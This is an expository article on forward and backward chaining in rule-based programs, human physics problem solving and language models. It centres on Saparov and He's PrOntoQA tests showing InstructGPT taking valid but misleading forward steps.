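# Forward Chaining and Goal-Directed Search in Language Model Reasoning

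## Forward chaining and backward chaining on one small problem

Forward chaining and backward chaining are two ways of working out whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements. Forward chaining applies if-then rules to the known statements and keeps adding the results until it reaches the conclusion. Backward chaining starts at the conclusion, looks for a rule that would produce it, and checks whether that rule's conditions hold. Computer scientists developed both methods for programs that reason with explicit rules, long before language models existed. Researchers now use both terms for language models too, but they are harder to apply there because nobody programs a search procedure into a language model, and the text it writes may not show how it found its steps.

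Take these five statements:

1. Fae is a cat.
2. Cats are carnivores.
3. Carnivores are mammals.
4. Carnivores are not herbivorous.
5. Mammals are vertebrates.

The task is to prove that Fae is not herbivorous. The problem is a shortened version of one that Saparov and He used to test language models in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022).

Line 1 is a fact, a statement that the problem gives as true. Lines 2 to 5 are rules, which are if-then statements even though their wording omits the "if". Line 2, for example, means "if something is a cat, then it is a carnivore". The goal is the statement to prove or refute, here "Fae is not herbivorous".

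### Solving it forward

The problem needs only one kind of inference, modus ponens. If a rule and its condition both hold, so does its conclusion. In symbols, g(a) follows from ∀x(f(x) → g(x)) and f(a). The first step below takes f as "is a cat", g as "is a carnivore" and a as Fae. Suppose the reasoner tries the rules in the order listed.

1. At the start it knows that Fae is a cat.
2. Rule 2 applies, so Fae is a carnivore.
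3. Rules 3 and 4 now both apply. Rule 3 comes first, so Fae is a mammal.
4. Rule 4 comes next, so Fae is not herbivorous. This is the goal, and the reasoner stops.

"Fae is a mammal" is valid but is not part of the proof. A reasoner that always followed up its newest fact would have derived "Fae is a vertebrate" before returning to rule 4. More rules lead to more unneeded deductions. In the full version of the problem, mammals are also warm-blooded, vertebrates are animals and animals are multicellular. Forward chaining run to the end then derives seven new facts, five of which are not used in the proof.

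The textbook section *Propositional Definite Clauses* gives the general procedure. The reasoner keeps a set of everything known so far. It picks any rule whose conditions are all in the set and whose conclusion is not, adds the conclusion, and repeats until no rule qualifies. It uses the goal only to check whether it has finished, not to choose the next rule.

### Solving it backward

Now start from the other end.

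1. The goal is "Fae is not herbivorous". Only rule 4 concludes that anything is not herbivorous, and its condition is being a carnivore.
2. The reasoner therefore has to prove "Fae is a carnivore". Only rule 2 concludes that, and its condition is being a cat.
3. That leaves "Fae is a cat", which is line 1. Nothing remains to prove.

"Fae is a carnivore" and "Fae is a cat" are subgoals, statements that the reasoner must prove so that a rule can prove the goal. The reasoner never considers rules 3 and 5. The textbook's backward procedure keeps a set of statements still to prove, replaces one with the conditions of a rule that concludes it, and succeeds when the set is empty. For Fae, the set goes from {not herbivorous} to {carnivore} to {cat} to the empty set. (The textbook's simple language has no "not", so "not herbivorous" would have to count as a single property.)

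Step 1 relies on a small operation that programs have to carry out explicitly. Rule 4 applies to anything, while the goal is about Fae. To use the rule, the reasoner must notice that replacing X with Fae turns "X is not herbivorous" into the goal. Logicians call this kind of matching unification. *Proofs and Substitutions*, a later section of the same textbook, defines two expressions as unifying if some substitution for their variables makes them identical. No substitution turns "X is a mammal" into "Fae is not herbivorous", so rule 3 is not a candidate.

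Matching can also supply the answer to a question. The same section uses the rule that a person P was born in a place L if some place S is part of L and P was born in S. To find who was born in Colombia, a backward reasoner sets L to Colombia and gets two subgoals, which are to find a place S that is part of Colombia and a person P who was born in S. The department of Atlántico is part of Colombia, so it satisfies the first. To find a person born in Atlántico, the reasoner applies the rule again with the city of Barranquilla, which is part of Atlántico. Shakira is known to have been born in Barranquilla, so P is Shakira.

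The depth of a proof, which researchers also count in "hops", is the number of rule applications on its longest chain. Fae's proof has depth two because it applies rule 2 and then rule 4. A proof that Fae is a vertebrate would have depth three. Depth is a property of the proof, so it is the same whether the reasoner found the proof by forward or backward chaining.

Search effort depends on both the direction and the problem. The number of possible next steps at a point in a search is its branching factor. In the Fae problem, forward chaining reaches a fork at "Fae is a carnivore", where two rules apply, while backward chaining has no forks. If we add the rules "dogs are carnivores" and "weasels are carnivores", backward chaining also has a fork and may waste time trying to prove that Fae is a dog. Forward chaining never uses the new rules because it starts from the fact that Fae is a cat.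 Comparing the two directions on only one version of the problem would therefore mostly show the effect of that version's rules.

### What a language model does with such a problem

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how such a model generates text. A program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text, and runs the network on the longer text, repeating these steps until the model produces an end marker. The input for each new token therefore includes everything the model has written so far.

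A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Researchers first got models to write one by putting worked examples in the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin note that modern models write such chains by default because developers train them on problems with checkable answers and reward correct ones. Models trained this way that write long reasoning before they answer are called reasoning models.

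A forward pass is one run of the network, from input text to a prediction of the next token. "Forward" here means that the computation goes from the input through a stack of layers to the output. The term is unrelated to forward chaining, so a forward pass could still work out subgoals on the way.

At each layer, the network computes a new vector for every position in the text from the vectors of the layer below. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) concludes from this that information can travel at most L steps in one pass through L layers, which limits how much deduction the network can do in that pass. But writing T tokens gives it T passes in sequence, and the written tokens carry results from each pass to the next.

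A network with L layers can still carry out more than L steps of deduction, because all positions work in parallel. One layer might join "cats are carnivores" to "carnivores are not herbivorous" at one position while joining other pairs at other positions, and the next layer can then join the results. For an idealised network with sufficiently large vectors, *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) puts the maximum number of reasoning steps between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2. This gives three or four steps for three layers and seven to thirteen for four. A three-layer network trained for the purpose reached the predicted maximum.

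Learning to do it can be much harder. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on problems of two, three and four hops. The models learned to answer in a single pass, but as the number of hops increased, the number of layers they needed grew linearly and the amount of training data grew exponentially. The paper also gives a theoretical reason why the number of layers must grow in this setting, so the number of hops an extra layer allows evidently depends on the set-up.

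Either way, two hops is not much for a model with dozens of layers, and the strongest models of 2026 answer some questions that take several hops without writing any reasoning. A model could well have solved the Fae problem before it writes its first word. This becomes less plausible as proofs get longer. When a chain of thought lifts accuracy above what the network could reach without one, the model has to do part of the work in the text. *Ceiling of a Task* proves that the chain must then contain a sequence of steps that each depend on earlier ones, and that longer inputs require a longer sequence.

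### Three things that can have a direction

Suppose a model answers the Fae problem like this: Fae is a cat; cats are carnivores; Fae is a carnivore; carnivores are not herbivorous; Fae is not herbivorous. The text runs from the fact to the goal, but the model may not have chained forward to produce it.

But a backward reasoner would write exactly the same thing if it found the proof first and then presented it in the usual order. It would search from "not herbivorous" to "carnivore" to "cat", then write those steps in reverse. *Propositional Definite Clauses* points out that a proof found in either direction can be used to construct the corresponding proof in the other. The entry on bottom-up and top-down processing in the Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence compares backward search to planning a route from the destination. You still have to travel the route forwards afterwards, but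 that isn't forward search, because the search is already over.

So the order of search, in which the reasoner finds the steps, can differ from the written order, in which the lines of the proof appear. Whether the written order is forward or backward depends on the content of the lines. A language model always produces its tokens from left to right, but it can still write a backward-chaining step such as "to show that Fae is not herbivorous, it is enough to show that Fae is a carnivore".

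A proof without a detour also does not show whether the model chained forward or backward. A forward reasoner that picked at random between rules 3 and 4 would produce the same proof half the time. It might also have picked rule 4 because it was taking the goal into account. For language models, it is useful to distinguish "goal-directed" from "backward", though the encyclopedia treats them as synonyms. Goal-directed search is any search in which the goal affects the choice of the next step. Backward chaining is the main kind, but forward steps chosen with the goal in mind also count. A detour in the text is somewhat more informative. If the model writes "Fae is a mammal", a step that Saparov and He would class as valid but misleading, the goal probably did not guide that choice, or guided it badly.

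The network's internal computation, what it does between reading its input and producing the next token, may follow the written order, the reverse order, or neither. It follows neither when it joins rules as described above, combining "cats are carnivores" and "carnivores are not herbivorous" into "cats are not herbivorous" without using the fact about Fae or the goal.

Surveys do not always draw these distinctions. *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies chain-of-thought prompting as forward reasoning and reserves "backward" for methods that break a problem into subproblems. This is a reasonable description of how the methods are set up, but it leaves open how a model arrived at the steps in a chain that appears to run forward.

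### The other "backward reasoning"

Many papers use "backward reasoning" for a different task, in which the solver knows the answer and has to recover a missing part of the question. Deb, Oza and colleagues (2023), in *Fill in the Blank*, removed one number from school mathematics problems, gave models the final answer, and asked for the missing number. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (2023) uses the same task to check candidate answers. If a candidate lets the model recover a masked number correctly, that counts in its favour. Ranaldi and Pucci (2025), in *Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked models to reconstruct the original question from its answer.

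In Fae's case, this would mean being told that Fae is not herbivorous and completing "Fae is a ...". Both "cat" and "carnivore" would work. Philosophers call this abduction, which is reasoning to an explanation of something already accepted, and it often has more than one possible result. Deb and colleagues describe their own task as a special case with a unique answer. Backward chaining, by contrast, searches for a deduction, in which the problem supplies all the premises and the conclusion is in doubt.

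Accuracy on problems with a number blanked out is weak evidence of the direction in which a model searches for a proof. GPT-4 solved 92.8 percent of one set of problems in their ordinary form and 38.6 percent with a number blanked out. When Deb and colleagues had the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo restate each blanked problem in that set with an x and then solve for x, its accuracy rose from about 11 to 36 percent. Solving for x from the stated quantities is ordinary forward work, so GPT-4's lower score is not clear evidence of a weakness in working backward from a goal. Below, "backward" always means from the goal towards the facts.

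### What could show the direction

When a language model gets from premises to a conclusion, does it derive facts until it reaches the goal, work back from the goal, or do something else? And where one direction seems to work better, did the problems make that direction easier, as the Fae problem does for backward chaining?

The written steps are the easiest evidence to collect. They include the detours and subgoals that the model put on the page, but not whatever it worked out before writing. Researchers can also change the input, for instance by shuffling the premises or swapping the start and the goal of a problem, and check whether accuracy changes. A drop shows that the model is sensitive to order, although several kinds of search could produce the same sensitivity. Researchers can also train otherwise similar models to write proofs in different directions and compare how well they learn.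 These comparisons are better evidence of what a network can learn than of what an existing model does by default. To study the internal computation, researchers have to read intermediate results from the network's layers, or alter them and check whether the answer changes.

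## The two directions as classical search algorithms

In a program with explicit rules, the code fixes the direction of the search, and the steps are countable. Forward chaining is a form of breadth-first search, while backward chaining is usually a depth-first search. The number of steps each takes depends mostly on the structure of the rule set.

### Forward chaining as a loop

The simplest version applies every rule it can in each round:

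```
FORWARD(facts, rules, goal)
    known := facts
    repeat
        new := all conclusions of rules whose conditions
               are all in known, minus those already in known
        add new to known
    until goal is in known, or new is empty
    return whether goal is in known
```

If the goal never turns up, the loop ends when a round adds nothing. Computer scientists call the final set a fixed point because another round would leave it unchanged. Garg, in *Horn and 2-SAT Satisfiability*, calls it the least model, the smallest set of true statements that satisfies all the facts and rules, and notes that it is unique. The order in which a program applies the rules can therefore change how long it takes, but not what it can eventually derive.

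Round one adds everything one rule application away from the facts, round two adds everything two applications away, and so on. This is breadth-first search, which explores all the nearest points before moving further out. In the Fae problem, round one adds "carnivore", round two adds "mammal" and "not herbivorous", and then the loop stops. A rule with several conditions can be applied only after all of them are known.

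The loop wastes effort because each round repeats the deductions of the earlier ones. Suppose Ann is the parent of Ben, Ben of Carol, Carol of Dan, and Dan of Eve. Under one rule, every parent is an ancestor. Under the other, X is an ancestor of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is an ancestor of Z. To find all ten ancestor pairs, the loop makes 4, 7, 9, 10 and 10 deductions in its five rounds, 40 in all, and discards 30 of them as already known.

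Datalog, a rule language for databases, avoids this with semi-naive evaluation. After the first round, a rule may apply only if at least one of its conditions matches a fact that the previous round added. The rounds then take 4, 3, 2 and 1 deductions, so the program derives each pair exactly once.

Production systems also chain forward, but the "then" part of a rule is an action that can change or delete entries in a working memory as well as add them. In each cycle, the program finds the rules whose conditions match, picks one by a fixed policy, and carries out its action. Because actions can delete entries, the order in which rules run can affect the result. OPS5, a production-system language that Charles Forgy developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1970s, stores partial matches between cycles, so when the memory changes, it rechecks only the rules affected.

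The best-known OPS5 program is R1, later called XCON, which configured VAX computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Forward chaining suited this job because the customer's order supplied the parts at the start, and nobody could specify the exact configuration in advance.

A production system can still be goal-directed. Its working memory may contain an entry such as "current goal: hold the bananas", and rules with this entry as a condition apply only while the goal is active.

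### Counting the missing conditions

For rules without variables, a program doesn't need rounds at all. It can keep a counter for each rule with the number of conditions still missing, and an agenda of statements to process. William Dowling and Jean Gallier published this method for if-then rules in 1984:

```
COUNT-FORWARD(facts, rules, goal)
    known := empty set
    for each rule r: missing[r] := number of conditions of r
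    agenda := facts
    while agenda is not empty
        take a statement s from agenda
        if s is not in known
            add s to known
            for each rule r that has s among its conditions
                missing[r] := missing[r] - 1
                if missing[r] = 0
                    put the conclusion of r on agenda
    return whether goal is in known
```

Take the facts a and b and four rules:

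1. If a and b, then c.
2. If c, then d.
3. If b and d, then e.
4. If e and f, then g.

The counters start at 2, 1, 2 and 2. Processing a lowers the first counter to 1. Processing b lowers it to 0, which puts c on the agenda, and also lowers the third counter to 1. Then c yields d, and d yields e. Processing e lowers the last counter to 1, where it stays because the algorithm never processes f.

The four rules have seven conditions in total, and the program has lowered a counter six times. It lowers a counter at most once per condition, because it processes each statement only once. The running time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the rule set, whereas a program that rescans all the rules after every new fact can take time proportional to the square of that length.

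Van Gelder (1995) writes in *Linear Time Unit Resolution for Propositional Formulas* that Dowling and Gallier adapted the algorithm from one that finds which symbols in a formal grammar can produce an empty string. Van Gelder describes a more general version for clauses, which are lists of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. The program counts the alternatives it has not yet ruled out in each clause, and when only one remains, that one must be true. In a test where he supplied a formula's 3,296 clauses in four equal batches, each batch took about a quarter of the total time, so adding clauses did not force the program to start again.

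Dowling and Gallier's method handles rules called Horn formulas. The lecture slides *Horn Formulas* use one format for facts, rules and goals. A fact is a rule with no conditions. A goal A becomes "if A, then contradiction", so deriving the contradiction proves A.

Dowling and Gallier also gave a linear-time algorithm that starts from the goal, though Van Gelder mentions that it later needed a correction. For rules without variables, then, both directions have the same worst case, since either may have to go through the whole rule set once. They differ in how many rules they go through on a particular problem.

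### Backward chaining as depth-first search

Backward chaining has a short recursive definition:

```
PROVE(goal)
    if goal is a fact, return true
    for each rule that concludes goal
        if PROVE(c) is true for every condition c of the rule
            return true
    return false
```

The calls form an AND-OR tree. An OR node is a choice of rules, only one of which has to succeed, and an AND node is a list of conditions that must all succeed. With the extra rules about dogs and weasels, "Fae is a carnivore" is an OR node with three branches. The procedure is depth-first because it follows one branch all the way down before it tries the next.

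Prolog, a programming language built on this procedure, tries rules in the order the programmer wrote them. Its version, called SLD resolution, also handles variables. It keeps a list of subgoals, unifies the first with the conclusion of a rule, and replaces it with that rule's conditions. It then applies the same substitution to the rest of the list, which matters when conditions share a variable. In the Colombia example, if the program picks a place and finds nobody born there, it has to go back and pick another, which Prolog programmers call backtracking.

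MYCIN, a medical program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, worked backward to identify the bacteria behind an infection and recommend drugs. It looked for rules that could identify the organism, then for rules that could establish those rules' conditions, and asked the physician for information the rules could not supply. Because its rules carried degrees of certainty, it usually tried all the relevant ones instead of stopping at the first success. Working backward kept the questions relevant to the diagnosis, whereas a forward program would have needed the patient's data before it could start, including test results that might be irrelevant.

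### Loops and repeated subgoals

The short procedure above can run forever. Suppose one rule is that if X is married to Y, then Y is married to X. To prove that Ann is married to Ben, the program tries to prove that Ben is married to Ann, which leads it back to trying to prove that Ann is married to Ben. Forward chaining doesn't loop on this rule because it adds each statement only once.

A program can avoid simple loops by giving up on a subgoal that already appears above it on the same branch. This check doesn't help if every step creates a new subgoal, as when proving a claim about the number n requires proving it about n + 1. A depth limit stops such a search, but may also cut off a proof that lies just below the limit. Iterative deepening runs the search with a limit of one, then two, then three, until it finds a proof. With three choices at each step and a proof at depth four, the four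 runs generate at most 3 + 12 + 39 + 120 = 174 nodes, compared with 120 for a single run with a limit of four.

Repeated subgoals can require far more work. Suppose a stack has ten levels, and each level's statement needs two conditions that both depend on the statement one level down. The stack contains only 31 different statements, but backward chaining that doesn't store its results proves the bottom one twice for level one, four times for level two, and 2^10 = 1,024 times for level ten. Forward chaining derives each of the other 30 statements once.

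The remedy is to store results, a technique logic programmers call tabling. The program records each subgoal with the answers found so far and looks them up when the subgoal recurs. If a subgoal recurs while its own proof is still under way, the program suspends that branch and resumes it when answers arrive. Treating the repeated subgoal as false could make the program record wrong results. Suppose p follows from q, q follows from p, and p also follows from the fact r. A program that starts on p, tries q, and treats the repeated p as false would record q as unprovable, although r proves p and p proves q.

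### What each direction costs

Suppose that every rule has one condition, every statement is a condition of three rules, and each statement is the conclusion of only one rule. The goal is four steps from the single starting fact. A forward search generates up to 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 nodes. If it stops as soon as it generates the goal, and the goal is equally likely to be anywhere in the last layer, it generates 80 on average. A backward search has only one possible move at each step, so it reaches the starting fact in 4 steps.

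If every arrow is reversed, each statement leads to one other but is the conclusion of three rules. Forward chaining then takes 4 steps, while backward chaining may have to generate 120 nodes.

A third possibility is to search from both ends and stop when the two searches meet. If the branching factor is 3 in both directions, each side needs only two layers, and 2 × (3 + 9) = 24 nodes are enough.

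| Branching forward | Branching backward | Forward search | Backward search | Two layers from each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 120 | 4 | 14 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 120 | 14 |
| 3 | 3 | 120 | 120 | 24 |

These differences grow quickly with depth. With a branching factor of b, a full search to depth d generates b + b² + … + b^d nodes. For b = 3 and d = 8 this comes to 9,840, while two searches of depth four generate 240 in total.

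The usual rule is to search from the side that branches less, but the number of starting points also matters. If the Fae problem listed 99 more cats, forward chaining would produce 300 new facts in two rounds, three for each cat, while backward chaining would still need only two rules. If someone wanted to know everything that follows about Fae, backward chaining would have no particular goal to start from. The same arithmetic applies to Selection-Inference and LAMBADA, two later programs that have a language model carry out each step.

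The table also leaves out rules with several conditions. A backward search has to prove every condition, so a rule can create several subgoals even when it is the only one that could prove the goal. Forward chaining may have already proved those conditions, or it may have to derive many other facts before it proves the last one.

### Mixtures of the two

Searching from both ends is called bidirectional search. Ira Pohl, who studied it around 1970 for finding paths through graphs, proposed always extending the side with fewer nodes waiting. In the first row of the table, this reduces the work from 14 nodes to at most 6, because after one forward layer three nodes are waiting on the forward side and only one on the backward side. The program does not need to know the branching factors beforehand, but it must store the nodes it has reached so that it can detect when the two searches meet. Bidirectional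 search is harder to apply to proofs, because a rule with several conditions needs a separate connection to the facts for each condition.

Means-ends analysis, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed for their General Problem Solver, alternates between the two directions. The program compares the current situation with the goal, looks for an action that would reduce the difference, and makes that action's missing requirements into subgoals. For example, someone in Leeds who has to be in Lisbon needs to cover a long distance, so they choose a flight. They have to be at an airport to take it, so getting to the airport becomes a subgoal. Once there, they take the flight to Lisbon and compare their new situation with the goal.

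Chi, Glaser and Rees (1981), in *Expertise in Problem Solving*, report that people solving puzzles use means-ends analysis to some degree. The method can fail when a solution requires moving away from the goal temporarily. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, two people who have already crossed the river have to come back at one point, and a solver who must reduce the difference from the goal at every step will reject that move.

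Magic sets, a database technique from the 1980s, make forward chaining goal-directed by rewriting the rules. In the example of the five relatives, ordinary forward chaining derives all ten ancestor pairs even if someone wants only Carol's descendants. The rewritten program starts with an extra fact, "someone asked about Carol". Under a new rule, if someone asked about X, and X is a parent of Y, then someone asked about Y. The old rules now apply only to people someone has asked about. The new rule adds Dan and Eve to these people, so the program derives only three pairs: Carol–Dan, Carol–Eve and Dan–Eve.

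The rewritten program represents subgoals as facts and runs on an ordinary forward-chaining engine, but it examines roughly what a backward chainer with tabling would. It arguably works in both directions, since it derives subgoals from the goal and builds answers from the facts.

### Writing out a finished proof

A finished proof is a tree with the conclusion at the root and the facts at the leaves. With the four lettered rules above, e follows from b and d, d follows from c, and c follows from a and b.

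A postorder traversal visits everything below a statement before the statement itself. For this proof it gives b, a, b, c, d, e, so every premise comes before the conclusion it supports. A preorder traversal visits the statement first and then everything below it, which gives e, b, d, c, a, b. Both take one pass through the tree and use no information about how the program found the proof.

A single backward search can print its steps with either the conclusion or the premises first. The recursive procedure above starts each subgoal before its conditions but finishes the conditions before the subgoal. In a search without dead ends, printing a line whenever the procedure starts a subgoal puts the conclusion first, while printing a line whenever it succeeds puts the premises first, so the output looks just like forward chaining.

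The version that prints only successes also omits dead ends. If the search tries to prove "Fae is a dog" and fails, the attempt doesn't appear in the text.

### Physicists and students

Psychologists have studied the same two directions in people. Chi and colleagues illustrate them with two formulas, one relating a, b and e, the other relating c, d and e. The solver knows a, b and c and must find d. Working forward, the solver starts with the first formula because a and b are known, uses it to find e, and then uses the second formula to find d. Working backward, the solver starts with the second formula because it contains d, notices that e is missing, and turns to the first formula to find it.

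*Models of competence in solving physics problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) describes two computer models of people solving mechanics problems. The expert model looks for an equation with only one unknown quantity, marks that quantity as known, and repeats this until it reaches the answer. The novice model looks for an equation that contains the target quantity and makes any unknown quantity in it the next target. When this chain reaches the given values, the model works forward from them to obtain the answer. The models closely matched the order in which human solvers applied physical principles.

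In one of the problems, a block slides down a slope of known length, angle and friction. Hambrick (1998), summarizing a companion article by the same group, explains that novices start from an equation for the block's final speed and then look for the quantities it requires. Experts first calculate quantities such as the acceleration, often without mentioning the equation.

Experts use the method that is less guided by the goal, and the usual explanation is that their forward steps are backward steps that have become automatic. A later program by Larkin, which Chi and colleagues describe, shows how this could happen. It starts by working backward and stores a new rule whenever it succeeds in using an equation. After solving for acceleration from two speeds and a time, for example, it stores "if you know both speeds and the time, you know the acceleration". With practice, it comes to use the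 stored rules instead, and so works forward. The program learns each rule after a single success, much faster than people do, and it cannot merge several steps into one, which experts often do.

Chi and colleagues prefer an account based on recognition, in which an expert identifies the type of problem and then carries out a familiar procedure for it. This may involve very little search, so a forward sequence of equations does not necessarily mean that the expert searched forward. The two accounts are compatible, since practice could produce these procedures.

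The evidence is also limited. An earlier study by Simon and Simon used similar models and compared only one expert with one novice. The models reproduce the order in which people produced equations, but a person may have planned the solution before producing the first one. The contrast may also depend on how inexperienced the novices are, since comparisons of physicists with students who had completed a college course found no clear difference in strategy.

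Textbook problems probably also favour the forward method. They tend to supply just the few quantities the solution needs, so someone who calculates whatever they can will rarely do much unnecessary work. In a problem with thirty measurements, most of them irrelevant, the same approach would produce many useless calculations. Chi and colleagues report that when the physics problems became harder, experts stopped simply working forward and turned to planning and means-ends analysis.

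## InstructGPT on proofs about invented categories

An observer sees only the lines that a language model writes, just as with a physicist. Saparov and He designed a test in which a program can check each line. In September 2022 they gave it to several versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Most of their results concern the strongest version, text-davinci-002, which they call InstructGPT.

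### How the problems are made

The test, PrOntoQA, is a program that generates new problems. It makes a chain of three to ten categories, each a subtype of the next, and gives most of them a property. It then places a named individual in a randomly chosen category and moves up the chain until the proof has the required number of steps. The last step leads either to another category or to a property.

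One problem in the paper has the following chain. The arrows mean "is a kind of", and each category's property stands in brackets.

```
jompus (sour) → rompus (not kind) → zumpus (feisty)
→ tumpus (small) → wumpus (opaque) → impus (brown)
→ dumpus (not hot) → vumpus (dull) → numpus
```

In one problem, Alex is a zumpus, and the model has to say whether "Alex is hot" is true or false. Under the problem's rules, Alex is also a tumpus, a wumpus, an impus and a dumpus, and dumpuses are not hot, so the answer is "false" after five hops. The invented words prevent the model from answering from memory. Other versions use real categories, arranged either truthfully, as in the Fae problem, or at random, which produces rules such as "all mammals are cats".

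The problem also contains a distractor, "Every yumpus is hot", although no rule makes Alex a yumpus. Without a distractor, InstructGPT got almost every answer right, probably because it could find the only rule about being hot and see whether it contained "not". This shortcut is half a backward step, since it finds the rule that settles the goal but doesn't check the rule's condition. It no longer works with the distractor, because the problem then has one rule for each answer.

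Each prompt contained eight solved problems followed by a new one. Saparov and He varied the number of hops (one, three or five), the kind of categories, and the order of the rules, which either matched the order of the proof or reversed it. These choices gave 18 combinations for InstructGPT. Including the tests of smaller models, the study had 48 conditions with 400 problems each.

### Grading each line

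The sentences follow a simple grammar, so a program can translate them into logic. "Every dumpus is not hot", for instance, becomes ∀x(dumpus(x) → ¬hot(x)). The program then grades each step in three respects:

- **Validity.** A step is strictly valid if it follows by modus ponens from the problem and the lines already written. It is broadly valid if it also requires joining two rules into one, as in "cats are mammals". Otherwise it is invalid.
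- **Atomicity.** A step is atomic if it takes exactly one rule application.
- **Usefulness.** A step is misleading if it starts from a statement in the correct proof and arrives at one outside it.

In the Fae problem, the grades look like this:

| Already established | Next conclusion | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fae is a cat | Fae is a carnivore | Valid, atomic, correct |
| Fae is a carnivore | Fae is a mammal | Valid, atomic, misleading |
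| Fae is a cat | Fae is not herbivorous | Valid, not atomic, correct |
| Fae is a carnivore | Every carnivore is a cat | Invalid |

By this definition, only the step that leaves the proof is misleading. If the model then goes from "mammal" to "vertebrate", that step counts as correct, although it is just as useless. A high share of correct steps is therefore weak evidence that the model was working toward the goal.

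A proof counts as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the facts to the conclusion, even if the proof also contains detours or invalid lines. Under the strictest measure, every step on that path must be atomic and strictly valid, while the most lenient measure also allows skipped steps and joined rules. Across the 48 conditions, the most lenient measure agreed best with label accuracy, the share of correct true-or-false answers.

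### Valid steps that miss the goal

In the five-hop problems with invented names, 93.2 percent of InstructGPT's steps were strictly valid, 2.4 percent broadly valid and 5.9 percent invalid. (These add up to more than 100, so at least one figure must be slightly off.) Yet when the rules ran in the opposite order to the proof, only 54.5 percent of the proofs were correct even by the lenient measure, about what a model would score by guessing true or false. InstructGPT did well with one and three hops. It also did much better with true real-world categories, where its performance did not drop between three hops and five. Saparov and He attribute this to background knowledge that let the model skip steps.

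They then looked in each failed proof for the first step that was not valid, atomic and correct. By far the most common was a step that was valid and atomic but misleading. Smaller models more often first went wrong with an invalid or skipped step, and none of these models beat chance.

In Alex's problem, one of the failures, InstructGPT correctly works up to "Alex is a dumpus". It then uses the rule that dumpuses are vumpuses instead of the rule that they are not hot, and continues to "numpus", the top of the chain, where no rule applies. It makes up the rule "Numpuses are jompuses", which returns it to the bottom of the chain. It works up to "zumpus" again, concludes that Alex is feisty, and answers "True".

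Some proofs recovered from a misleading step, but the longer the model stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return. This is partly because of how the problems are structured. Every further step from "vumpus" leads away from the goal, so the model has to go back to "Alex is a dumpus" and use the other rule.

A few of the recoveries may have been luck. *Testing the General Deductive Reasoning Capacity of Large Language Models*, the 2023 follow-up by Saparov, Pang and colleagues, describes a proof that continues past "carnivore" to "mammal" and reaches the right conclusion about Fae using the incorrect claim that mammals are not herbivorous. A checker that tests only validity accepts the conclusion because it follows from "Fae is a carnivore" a few lines earlier. This proof would apparently have counted as correct under the 2022 rules.

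### What "greedy" means here

*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Saparov's current group, describes the 2022 result as models reasoning "greedily at branch points". A greedy reasoner takes a step because it is available, without working out where it leads. The written search runs forward because each step starts from a fact the model already has, usually the newest.

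InstructGPT's forward chaining was incomplete. The loop in the previous section would have derived both "Alex is a vumpus" and "Alex is not hot" in the same round, whereas InstructGPT behaved more like a depth-first search that cannot reliably backtrack.

"Greedy" also describes generating text by always picking the most probable next token. Saparov and He used this method, so they checked whether it caused the errors. For each of 100 five-hop problems, they sampled 40 answers, grouped those that expressed the same proof, and chose the proof with the highest combined score. Accuracy was 56 percent, against 54.5 percent with greedy generation. In one problem, about Polly, the model gave a wrong proof a higher average probability per token than the right one (about 98 percent against 95), so a better search for probable text would not have helped there.

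In its wrong answers about whether Polly is angry, the model continues past the category that settles the question, then makes up a rule that wumpuses, or in another sample rompuses, are not angry. The goal evidently still influenced how the text ended, but not the earlier choice of which rule to apply at that category.

Saparov and He also tried worked examples that contained wrong turns and recoveries, hoping the model would learn depth-first search from them. Accuracy was 55 percent. With only 100 problems, either experiment could have missed an improvement of several points, but a large one would have shown up.

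### The forks exist in only one direction

As in the Fae problem, forks occur only in forward chaining, at every category with both a property and a supertype. In a backward search, each category has at most one subtype in the chain, and the property in question belongs to only one category in the chain.

The distractor hardly changes this. A backward reasoner that first tries to prove "Alex is hot" finds the rule about yumpuses, sees that no rule concludes that anything is a yumpus, and stops. It then tries "Alex is not hot" and works back through dumpus, impus, wumpus and tumpus to the given fact that Alex is a zumpus. It uses six rules in all, five of which belong to the proof.

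Forward chaining also takes little computation here. There are two choices at each category, but no further facts follow from the properties, so the search does not grow exponentially. A full breadth-first search derives two facts in each of five rounds, and five of the ten are part of the proof. InstructGPT's problem was therefore that it usually didn't try the one additional rule it needed, not that the search was too large.

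In the failed proofs, the model probably had not completed a backward search before writing, or had not used the result. If it had traced the goal back to "dumpus", the misleading step to "vumpus" would have served no purpose.

The successful proofs are harder to interpret, since a search in either direction could have produced them. Even a model that ignored the goal could choose correctly at four of the five forks in Alex's problem by always moving to the next category. And since the worked examples had the same number of hops as the test problem, the model could in principle have copied their length and chosen correctly at the remaining fork by counting hops.

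The failures also don't show that InstructGPT would have found backward chaining harder, since these problems have no forks in that direction. LAMBADA, the backward-chaining program, tests whether a model does better when outside code makes it reason backward from the goal, but not what the model does on its own.

The ordinary worked examples partly imposed the written order, because they all start from the fact about the individual and end at the goal. A model that imitates them will write its steps in that order, even if it found them in a different one. The strict measure also assumes this order, so if a model wrote the goal first and then worked back to the facts, its first line would count as a jump over several steps.

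In the two reversed problems that Saparov and He print, each category's supertype comes just before its property, so "Dumpuses are vumpuses" precedes "Every dumpus is not hot". In their version of the Fae problem, where the rules follow the order of the proof, the property comes first. The drop to 54.5 percent could therefore come partly from the wrong branch appearing first. Other groups later ran experiments on premise order alone.

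### Other rules and larger proofs

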